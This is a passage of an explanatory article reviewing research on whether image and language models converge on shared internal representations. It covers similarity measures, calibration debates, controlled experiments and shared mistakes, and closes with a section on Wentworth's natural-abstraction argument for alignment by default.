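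However, the overlap reached only 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two of each item's ten neighbors on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did, and this agreement fell after further training to classify pictures. The score therefore depends on a model's training as well as its ability.

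"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also cites a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who used a simple learned adapter to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet with part of one trained on pictures of places. The combined network still performed well. The two networks had learned from different picture collections, so this is better evidence against a shared-data explanation, although people took the photographs in both collections.

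### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues first point to the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night could rely on overall brightness, the color of the sky or whether the street lamps are on. If it also has to name objects and judge distances, far fewer representations will do. Training on more data has a similar effect, because each example adds a constraint.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives capacity as a reason networks might converge. Small networks may be unable to compute the best representation and may learn different approximations of it, while larger ones can get closer to it. This argument assumes that a best representation exists and that different objectives favor roughly the same one.

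Their last proposal is a bias toward simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suggest this tendency grows stronger as networks get larger.

These causes would not all affect the same learners. Pressure from many tasks should affect any learner that has to perform them. Deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, so the agreement this bias produces might not extend to a very different kind of learner. Huh and colleagues also mention causes that have little to do with the world, since developers often aim for human-like systems and favor methods that suit the available hardware. They don't expect convergence between specialized systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane.

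### Why pictures and text could lead to the same representation

The theoretical argument concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were drawn at random. The learner represents each observation a as a list of numbers, f(a). It scores the similarity of two observations, f(a) · f(b), by multiplying the numbers in the same positions of their lists and adding the results.

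Suppose that observations a and b occur close together with probability P(a, b). In randomly drawn pairs, they occur together with probability P(a) × P(b). The best way to tell the two kinds of pair apart is to use the ratio of these probabilities, so training pushes the similarity score toward its logarithm:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) that Huh and colleagues calculated for pairs of pixel colors. A learner with enough data and capacity therefore arranges observations by their PMI.

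Suppose that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same picture or the same sentence. Pictures and sentences are then two sets of labels for the same events. Changing the labels does not change how often events occur together, so the picture learner and the text learner learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave things out, which breaks this premise. Suppose red trucks, blue trucks and fire stations each appear in 10% of scenes. If a red truck and a fire station appear together in 4% of scenes, their PMI is log₂ (0.04 / 0.01) = 2. If a blue truck and a fire station appear together in 1%, their PMI is 0. A picture learner would place red trucks near fire stations and treat blue trucks as unrelated to them. But if every caption just says "truck", and no scene has both kinds, trucks appear in 20% of scenes and together with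 fire stations in 5%. The text learner would have a single PMI of log₂ (0.05 / 0.02) = 1.32 for all trucks, and more data would not remove this difference between the two learners.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their examples of what one medium cannot convey are the experience of watching a total solar eclipse and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two models' data share limits how much the models can agree. In a small test, more detailed captions increased agreement between language and vision models.

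The proof also assumes that each event appears equally often in both learners' data. If weddings make up a larger share of photographs than of written text, the two kinds of data will have different statistics even if every picture and sentence is complete.

### Neighbors and whole patterns

Neighborhood overlap ignores everything beyond an item's nearest neighbors. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. To calculate it, researchers make a table for each model, with the similarity of every pair of items, and adjust it so that each row and column averages zero. If K_A and K_B are the entries in the two tables,

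CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²)

where each sum covers the whole table. The two measures can give very different answers. Suppose that two models each place six things on a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so their neighborhood overlap for k = 1 is 1, the maximum. But the vehicles are between the animals and the fruit in model A, while the fruit is between the animals and the vehicles in model B, so their CKA is only 0.25.

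### Correcting for width and depth

The null baseline for neighborhood overlap is the overlap expected by chance. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbors. If the second model's ten neighbors are unrelated to the first model's, each of the first model's ten has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found an overlap of 0.16, about 16 times that.

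In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that the chance level for CKA rises with a network's width, the number of values in each representation. In a wide network, each item tends to be similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to unrelated items. Two networks can share this pattern of similarities without having learned anything in common, and CKA counts it as a match.

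Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance level as √(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1), where n is the number of items and d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.10 on average if both have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.39 if both have 400.

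Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. A model with 30 layers and one with 24 have 720 pairs of layers. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 720 scores would tend to exceed the highest of 100. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so their raw agreement could rise with ability because of their size alone.

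To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture. This keeps the width and depth of both models but destroys any relation between the items. They recalculated the highest score across layers for many shuffles and set a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

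or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. This can reverse a trend. If a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, its calibrated score is 0.25. If a larger model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, its calibrated score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures as in the original study. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

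| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another measure of the whole pattern | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighborhood overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Neighborhood overlap barely changed because its chance level depends only on the numbers of items and neighbors, which are the same for every model. Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far away the nearest items are, and found no agreement after calibration. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on distances or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation.

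Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. The highest raw score may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimension. The correction can therefore penalize a model for layers that did not produce its score. In Meta's first Llama models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at fixed layers in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend with language model size kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges.

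### What shuffling cannot rule out

The shuffling test shows whether two models agree more than unrelated models would, but not why they agree. If someone compares a network with an exact copy of it, the raw score is 1, and the calibrated score is also 1 because the correction leaves a perfect score unchanged. The agreement is real, but it exists only because one network was copied from the other. Two networks trained on the same web pages could pass the test for a similar reason.

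Kay and Regier's test of the World Color Survey could rule out chance, but not the effects of the speakers having similar eyes and naming the same color chips. Passing the shuffling test likewise makes chance a much less likely explanation for the agreement. But it gives no evidence about whether the agreement comes from the structure of the world or from common data or design, because any of these would produce agreement that shuffling destroys.

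Some of the vision models learned without captions or labels, so shared training text cannot explain their agreement with language models. But people probably photograph and write about many of the same subjects, and that overlap could still explain some of the agreement. The rising trend in agreement doesn't rule this out, since larger models may also be better at learning biases that images and text share.

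### From a thousand items to millions

With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbor of a lighthouse may just be the only other picture of a coast. Two models can then agree because the collection contains no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* with collections of up to 15 million captioned pictures. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbors and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbor.

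The larger collection also lowered the chance level, so 0.008 is still far above chance. Two vision models, or two language models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure does not always collapse in a large collection. But one of these comparisons was between two sizes of OpenLlama, which presumably shared much of their training, so part of that stability may come from shared data and design.

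Ten neighbors are also a smaller share of a larger collection. They make up about 1% of 1,024 items but less than one millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% instead, the overlap stayed about the same at every collection size. Stronger language models also agreed more with vision models on this measure, even among a million items, where the trend had disappeared with ten neighbors. Shi and colleagues likewise found fairly stable overlap when they kept the proportion fixed, and they attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer scale of comparison.

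The two groups largely agree about the measurements. Pictures and text lead to similar broad groupings, but models agree much less about which of many similar items is closest. Koepke and colleagues say this falls short of convergence on a single representation, which would require the details to match too. They also say we should expect the broad agreement because the internet data overlap.

The first version of their paper describes a test with ImageNet pictures and long captions written by one of Google's Gemini models. With 49 pictures per category, DINOv2's nearest neighbor was in the right category 46% of the time and OpenLlama's was 58% of the time. The two nearest neighbors were the same item only about 11% of the time. If both were always in the right category but otherwise random, they would match 1 time in 49, or about 2%. The result therefore shows some, but limited, agreement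 on details.

With only one picture per category, the two models chose the same item 23% of the time, although both chose an item from the right category only 12% of the time. They must often have made the same mistake, such as matching a bookstore with a library. Shared data could be the cause, but bookstores and libraries also look alike and have similar descriptions.

The revised paper tests whether short captions explain the disagreement. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Agreement then leveled off at 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and at 83% to 92% on CKA, which depends mostly on the few broadest patterns.

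Koepke and colleagues also used data without one-to-one pairs, with 11 captions for each picture or 12 pictures for each caption. The overlap fell again, but this is weaker evidence against the hypothesis. If a collection has 12 pictures of the same scene and one caption, the nearest neighbor of each picture will often be another of the 12, while the caption's nearest neighbor has to describe something else. So the overlap would fall even if both models represented the scene the same way. A version of the measure that adjusts for this stayed stable.

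Finally, Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models scored higher but agreed with DINOv2 less than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to predicting text. The study varied the language models much more than the vision models, so stronger vision models might still raise the agreement.

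### Shared structure without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the difference they found could come from either locality or the use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two.

You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. Their score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, much as neighborhood overlap did. They conclude that global structure converges too.

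They then gave less credit for a shared link, or a shared neighbor, when the two models disagreed about its length:

credit = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% longer than the other, the link gets a credit of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

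| Strictness | Neighbor score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, so the more important finding is that it also flattened the trend with model size. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart the items are.

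The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence for global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the models' trees were of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats a local measure. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend with model size.

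Differences in the training objective alone could make distances differ between models. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which two contrastive learners are trained on the same relation with different objectives. With enough data, both learners order all the distances the same way, but the distances themselves differ. Some of the paper's predictions failed in real networks that did not meet its assumptions, so the objective may not explain the differences in practice.

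Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer another explanation, more favorable to the original hypothesis. They propose that networks represent each thing as a weighted sum of a few attributes, and that all networks share the attributes but weight them differently. A lemon shares more attributes with a grapefruit than with a canary, so most networks will place it closer to the grapefruit. But a network that gives more weight to color will place the canary closer to the lemon than other networks do.

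As evidence, they broke representations down into such attributes and found that the attributes often matched better between vision and language models than the full representations did. They also found that language models agree more with text-embedding models about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as expected from random error due to limited data. This suggests that more data would remove some of the disagreement. But models trained on the same web pages would also agree more about common words, so the pattern does not show that the models are converging on the world.

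### How much the differences matter

Phillip Isola, senior author on the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he said. Focusing on convergence is a reasonable way to look for universals, but it can't show how common they are because it leaves out the concepts that networks don't share.

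Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors and later worked with Koepke on the larger tests, thinks the differences are more informative. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while people visit art museums because a catalog is not enough. Koepke and colleagues suspect that each kind of model organizes the world in its own way, much as a tick perceives the world through differences in temperature and a bat through echoes.

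### The statistics of the data and reality

Some philosophical critics accept the measurements but question the word "reality". *Reality and Practice* points out that the formal argument ends with a statistic about how often things occur together in the process that generates the data, and argues that the mathematics does not require the Platonic interpretation. It proposes instead that words and pictures are connected through what people do with them, within physical limits, and that networks converge on a snapshot of these changing practices.

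Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They let an event be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. In a footnote, they add that the Platonic reality could then be the statistical pattern of these observations itself. This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis much weaker, because the pattern depends on which subjects people photograph and write about. A learner with data from another source could converge on something else.

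*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across languages and media, but notes that words such as "unicorn" and "Sherlock Holmes" refer to nothing and that pictures of dragons depict nothing in the world. If a vision model and a language model both place dragons near castles, the cause must be the stories and pictures that people made. These are real, and a model of human culture should include them, but a learner that had never encountered human culture would have no reason to form the concept of a dragon.

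*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a further problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state inside a network occurs whenever the network receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. Finding a second network with the same pattern of similarities would not show which is right, because that network could make the same mistakes.

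Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with such a state. If the network uses it to predict barking, for example, that is some reason to think the state is about dogs rather than a certain shape. Similarity scores leave out this evidence because they compare how two networks arrange their inputs, but not how the networks use those arrangements.

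## Experiments that separate data, architecture and training objective

To find out why two networks agree, researchers have to change one thing the networks share and keep the rest the same. The ideal experiment would train networks with every combination of data, architecture and objective, which makes eight kinds of network if there are two options for each. It would also need several networks of each kind, trained from different random starting values, because networks can differ even if all three factors are identical. The scores below are invented to show how the comparison would work.

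| What differs between the two networks | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Starting values only | 0.80 |
| Starting values and data | 0.75 |
| Starting values and architecture | 0.70 |
| Starting values and objective | 0.45 |

Here, changing the objective lowers agreement by 0.35, changing the architecture lowers it by 0.10, and changing the data lowers it by 0.05, so the agreement depended mostly on the objective. A concept that still appeared after each of these changes, and after all three together, would be a good candidate for a universal driven by the environment.

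The ranking of the factors depends on how much researchers change each one. Replacing one collection of web photographs with another is a small change in the data, while replacing it with infrared images is a large one. The factors can also interact. If a new objective matters much more for one architecture than for another, an experiment that changes one factor at a time will miss that difference.

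Comparing existing models is cheaper than training new ones, but existing models tend to differ in several ways at once. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, transformers, the newer type of architecture, at first seemed to match people's behavior better than convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The difference disappeared when the comparison included only recent architectures. Training method and dataset size were also too strongly correlated to determine how much the method mattered.

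Researchers can train enough networks for a proper experiment. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* evaluates more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions, although it compares them with primate brains and behavior rather than with each other. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) comes closer to the ideal design, with 35 vision models that differ in architecture and objective but share their data and labels. It uses them to test whether similarity measures can detect which models have the same design. Even these architectures don't divide cleanly into types, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, each have features of the other type.

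### Overlapping examples and overlapping tasks

In their experiments on data, Li and colleagues kept the architecture, task and amount of data fixed and varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common, from none to all. They did this with networks that classified small photographs, networks that compressed and reconstructed them, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. The similarity of the two networks' representations, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap, even on kinds of pictures and text that were not in the training data. The networks that reconstructed photographs were a partial exception, perhaps because they were too small to learn much.

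Training networks on the same examples therefore makes them more alike. But even the training sets with no examples in common were not independent, because both came from the same collection. Testing the effect of independent data would require collections that different people made separately, ideally with different sensors.

To vary the task alone, Li and colleagues made pictures that combined a shape, a digit and a color. They trained two networks on the same pictures in every condition and varied how many attributes both networks learned to name. At the lowest overlap, one network learned the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of them shared, and at the highest, both learned all three. CKA between the networks rose with the overlap.

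However, the number of categories also rose, from 8 or 10 at the lowest overlap to 800 at the highest. The networks may have become more alike because a more detailed task leaves fewer workable solutions, as Huh and colleagues proposed, rather than because the two tasks matched. A fairer test would keep the number of categories constant.

Li and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how well the amount of overlap predicts CKA. The mutual information was 0.36 for data, 0.57 for tasks and 0.75 when both overlapped. These figures do not establish that tasks matter more than data, since they come from different sets of pictures and do not measure how far agreement would fall without the overlap. Agreement also did not always rise with overlap. On two photograph collections, networks with fewer categories in common agreed more about pictures like those they were trained on. All the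 networks were small, and the two in each pair had the same architecture.

### Different objectives

Shang and colleagues compared existing image models trained with six methods. For a given training objective, the choice of dataset had little effect on how similar the directions from one thing to another were across models. The objective had a larger effect, and similarity was higher for CLIP and DINO than for masked autoencoders.

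Shang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that data matter. One possible explanation is that individual examples can affect what a network learns when the training set is small, while large image collections are so similar overall that exchanging one for another changes little. In that case, Shang and colleagues' result would show that the datasets are alike, and data could still matter.

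They also changed models' objectives during training, which is a better test because each model can be compared before and after the change. First they trained CLIP further to classify ImageNet pictures. In the deep layers, the agreement between its directions and those of the original CLIP fell from 1.0 to 0.72, while the representation of each individual picture barely moved. The new pictures may have contributed to the fall. Next they trained an image classifier to imitate the way CLIP relates pictures to each other. The agreement between its directions and CLIP's rose from 0.48 to 0.74, while the similarity of individual representations hardly changed. Changing the objective can therefore strengthen or weaken one kind of agreement and leave another almost unchanged.

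*To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) proves that training networks on different objectives can limit how much they agree. Each objective favors certain items as neighbors. A network that has to reconstruct pictures might place a white dog near a white sofa, while one that matches pictures with captions might place it near a brown dog. If two objectives favor the same six of each picture's ten neighbors but differ on the other four, two perfectly trained networks can have an overlap of at most 0.6, and more training will not raise that limit.

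They estimated this limit for different kinds of vision model by measuring their average neighborhood overlap with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures.

| Training method of the vision model | Average overlap with language models |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.140 |
| SigLIP, which also uses captions | 0.134 |
| CLIP with further training | 0.112 |
| Self-distillation, as in DINOv2 | 0.109 |
| Classifying labeled pictures | 0.100 |
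| Reconstructing hidden parts of pictures | 0.058 |

As in Huh and colleagues' comparison, models trained on captions have an advantage. The gap between self-distillation and reconstruction is more informative, since neither method needs captions or labels. But these existing models may also differ in size and training pictures, so the objective is probably not the only cause of the gap.

The choice of test images can also affect such comparisons. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how similar pairs of models were on several image collections. Pairs that were relatively similar on one collection tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76. The pattern was most consistent for models trained without labels and least consistent for those trained with them. A ranking of causes based on one image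 collection may therefore not hold for another, particularly if the models were trained with labels.

### Different architectures and different starting values

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) studied groups of networks that each varied in one respect. One group had 20 copies of the same network, differing only in their random starting values. Another had 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. A third had nine networks with the same architecture but different training tasks, such as classifying objects, detecting how far a picture had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles.

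Chen and Bonner divided each network's representations into dimensions, which are independent directions in which the representations vary, and scored each dimension rather than each pair of networks. They used the other networks in the group to predict each picture's position along a dimension. The dimension's universality is the median correlation between the predicted and actual positions. It is 1 if every other network can predict the positions perfectly and 0 if they cannot predict them at all.

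In all three groups, including the 20 copies with the same architecture, task and data, most dimensions scored near 0 and a few scored near 1. Two networks with different architectures may therefore differ on many dimensions for reasons unrelated to architecture. Without a group that varies only in its starting values, a researcher could mistake random variation for an effect of architecture.

The universal dimensions also matched human brain activity best. Chen and Bonner used brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. Across the three groups, a dimension's universality correlated with its similarity to brain activity at 0.61 to 0.68, or 0.29 to 0.40 after accounting for how much of a network's variation each dimension explained. Untrained networks also had some universal dimensions, but these resembled brain activity much less, so training seems to produce shared structure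 that random networks lack.

A brain differs from all these networks in its design and in what it has learned from, so its agreement with them is unusually good evidence. But the networks with different architectures all learned from ImageNet, and the test pictures were also photographs. The universal dimensions are therefore unlikely to come from a specific architecture, though they could still come from common features of the photographs people take.

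### Networks that have learned nothing

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models with untrained versions of the same models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Average CKA was higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), as was neighborhood overlap (0.592 compared with 0.435). Shang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no agreement between the directions in untrained networks.

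Both results can be correct. An untrained network transforms its input in a random but fixed way, so inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar representations. Two problems with the same layout and many of the same words could have similar representations in almost any untrained language model. Shuffling the items would remove this agreement between networks, but using untrained networks as the baseline keeps it.

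The measure determines how much this surface similarity counts. CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. Shang and colleagues first rescaled each network's representations so that they varied equally in every direction.

Suppose that two untrained networks have one direction in common, which reflects the length of the text and has a variance of 9. Each network also has ten directions that are unrelated to anything in the other, with a variance of 1 each. Over a large number of texts, their scores would be:

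CKA before rescaling = 9² / (9² + 10 × 1²) = 0.89

CKA after rescaling = 1² / (1² + 10 × 1²) = 0.09

Shang and colleagues' measure would also average about 0.09. CKA indicates near-perfect agreement before the rescaling, even though the networks share only one direction in both cases.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports opposite trends within a single pair of models, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's FLAN-T5.

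| Measure, in the middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes, another measure of the whole pattern | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Neighborhood overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made these two models look less alike on the first two measures and more alike on the third. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the difference to a few very large values in the trained networks' representations, which dominate CKA but have less effect on the order of an item's neighbors.

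This does not explain why neighborhood overlap fell with training in *Convergence Without Understanding*, but the inputs may. That study used whole problems, which share layouts and words, and an untrained network can preserve those similarities. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of concepts with dissimilar names, which give an untrained network few such similarities to preserve.

Large values and simple features can also distort comparisons between trained networks. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on how complex the features are and how common they are in the data. A score that mostly reflects simpler features might therefore miss a complicated concept that two networks have both learned.

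*Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics, but the lower score after training does not establish this. Training could add agreement about a problem's meaning while removing more agreement about its layout, which would also lower the score. The result also depends on which layers researchers compare, since the paper reports a CKA of 0.944 in the models' middle layers, above the average for untrained models. The untrained models do show that a CKA of 0.8 is not necessarily evidence that two networks have learned anything in common. On Shang and colleagues' measure, by contrast, untrained networks show near-zero agreement, so architecture alone cannot explain the agreement between trained networks.

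### Architecture compared with company and data

Cárdenas Piepereit also asked whether a model's architecture or its origin better predicts which other models it resembles. Three of the four models, from Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral, process each word using only the words before it, while the part of FLAN-T5 in the study also uses the words after it. CKA in the middle layers was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models, but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by CKA, architectural family appears to predict similarity better than company or data source does. Neighborhood overlap showed no clear separation between the two architectures.

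Each of the four models came from a different company, so we can't tell whether two models from the same company would have agreed even more. FLAN-T5 differed from the others in both architecture and training objective, and either difference could explain its low scores.

In a second test with the same limitation, Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's representations into another's, then checked whether each result was closest to the correct question out of 20. Translation succeeded 45% to 50% of the time among the three similar models, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate expected by chance. FLAN-T5 does seem to differ from the others, but showing why would require a model with its architecture and the others' training objective.

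Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić provide broader evidence that architecture matters. They measured neighborhood overlap between families of models before and after training. Overlap between the untrained networks correlated with overlap between the trained ones (0.69 for vision models and 0.91 for text models). We would expect this if architectures with similar biases learn similar representations. But developers may also train similar architectures in similar ways, which could produce the same correlation. The same families also appear in many of the pairs, so there are fewer independent observations than pairs.

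### The order of training

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* used 20 pairs of small networks to test the effect of earlier training. The two networks in each pair started with identical parameters. One learned to recognize the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

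In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, their average CKA was about 0.86 in the two layers examined, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for 3% of the test pictures. In a longer run with five pairs, CKA was about 0.81 after 50,000 steps. The effect did not depend on learning different digits first, since it also appeared when both networks learned all ten digits from the start but saw upright and rotated ones in opposite orders.

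The title makes the result sound more dramatic than it is, since 0.86 is still fairly high agreement. The networks also retained much the same information. When the researcher trained new classifiers on the two networks' representations, using 500 labeled examples per digit, the classifiers performed almost equally well. The remaining difference shrank in all five pairs tested with LeakyReLU, which lets neurons keep learning when they would otherwise be inactive. Neurons that stop learning early may therefore be part of the cause, though five pairs are too few to be sure.

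All these networks had one simple design and learned only handwritten digits. Large language models usually learn from a mixture of subjects from the beginning, so the order may matter less for them. But the two networks here differed even though they had seen the same digits, so not every disagreement should be treated as evidence against a universal.

### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared right answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Each question in Kim and colleagues' tests had three wrong options. When two random guessers both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time, while a model and its exact copy always do. Each matching mistake therefore triples the odds of copying over independent guessing, and ten in a row multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

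That calculation assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. But two learners that had seen whales only from a distance might well both decide they were fish, even if they had never had any contact with each other. Suppose that one option accounts for 80% of wrong answers and the other two for 10% each. When two independent models were both wrong, they would then make the same mistake 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Ten matching mistakes would multiply the odds in favor of copying by only about 64.

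The 60% average that Kim and colleagues found does not by itself show that models have a common source. Independent models could match it if about 75% of the wrong answers to each question went to the same option.

Differences between pairs of models are better evidence. If a wrong option is misleading, most models should choose it, but the two Llama models with a common base made the same mistake 97% of the time. Each pair gets a somewhat different set of questions wrong, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap between this pair and the others is probably too large for misleading options to explain. Researchers could improve the test by giving the same questions to learners trained on separate data. If those learners also chose the same wrong option, the question would probably be misleading.

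*Convergence Without Understanding* found that models' representations were more alike on problems that both models got wrong (a CKA of 0.959) than on those that both got right (0.897). CKA was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), so the similarity did not require them to make the same mistake. The paper suggests that on hard problems, models spread their attention widely over the text instead of focusing on the parts that matter. Their representations would then depend more on the input and less on what each model had learned.

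The evidence for this is only a correlation, and part of the pattern may arise because the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each subject. Across all subjects, CKA was 0.067 higher for hard problems than for easy ones. Within subjects, the difference was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for common misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics, which average only about 0.02.

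### Answers that the world does not dictate

If two models agree on a question that has no correct answer, their agreement can't be explained by both being right. For example, two models that each picked a number from 1 to 100 independently and uniformly at random would match 1% of the time. If both nearly always picked 37, they might be derived from the same earlier model, or both might have learned a human habit from text.

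Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, in which a broad set of language models gave a much narrower range of responses to creative prompts than people did. Comparing models with people avoids the baseline problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in earlier work, because the subject of a prompt limits people's answers too and so can't by itself explain why models vary less. But the models also have similar training text, architectures and assistant training, and a comparison with people can't separate the effects of these similarities.

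The border between green and blue is partly arbitrary, since some languages put it in different places and many don't have one. If two models divide green from blue at exactly the same color chip, they have probably learned from text in the same language or in languages with similar color words. If both models place red next to orange, that is much weaker evidence of a common source, because networks trained only on pictures could do it too.

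## Human values as concepts a machine might share

If separately trained networks arrange colors alike, they might also form similar concepts of harm, fairness and goodness, and those concepts might match ours. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) sets out a hopeful argument of this kind, which has four steps:

1. The world has natural summaries, which keep the information that matters for prediction and leave out the rest.
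2. Capable learners find these summaries.
3. Human value concepts are among them.
4. A capable model will therefore contain human value concepts, and training only has to point the model to them.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, Wentworth gave a 10% to 20% chance that ordinary further training would produce an AI that pursues those values. The fourth step would therefore probably fail even in the best-known hopeful version of the argument. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7% to 14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

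### Information that matters far away

The first two steps make up the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, state that most human concepts summarize the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of learners converge on roughly the same concepts.

A tree, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position. These positions make almost no difference to someone across a field, because the moving air in between wipes out their effects. The tree's height and species still matter at that distance, and the species also provides information about trees in other forests. The concept "tree" keeps this kind of information and leaves out the rest.

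Accurate prediction does not require such a concept. A computer that simulated every molecule in a forest could predict everything the trees did without separately representing "tree". Wentworth argues that real systems can't handle so much detail, so they must use summaries. As evidence, Wentworth points to networks with different architectures and training data in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the representation, responds to trees.

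### The two conditions on a natural latent

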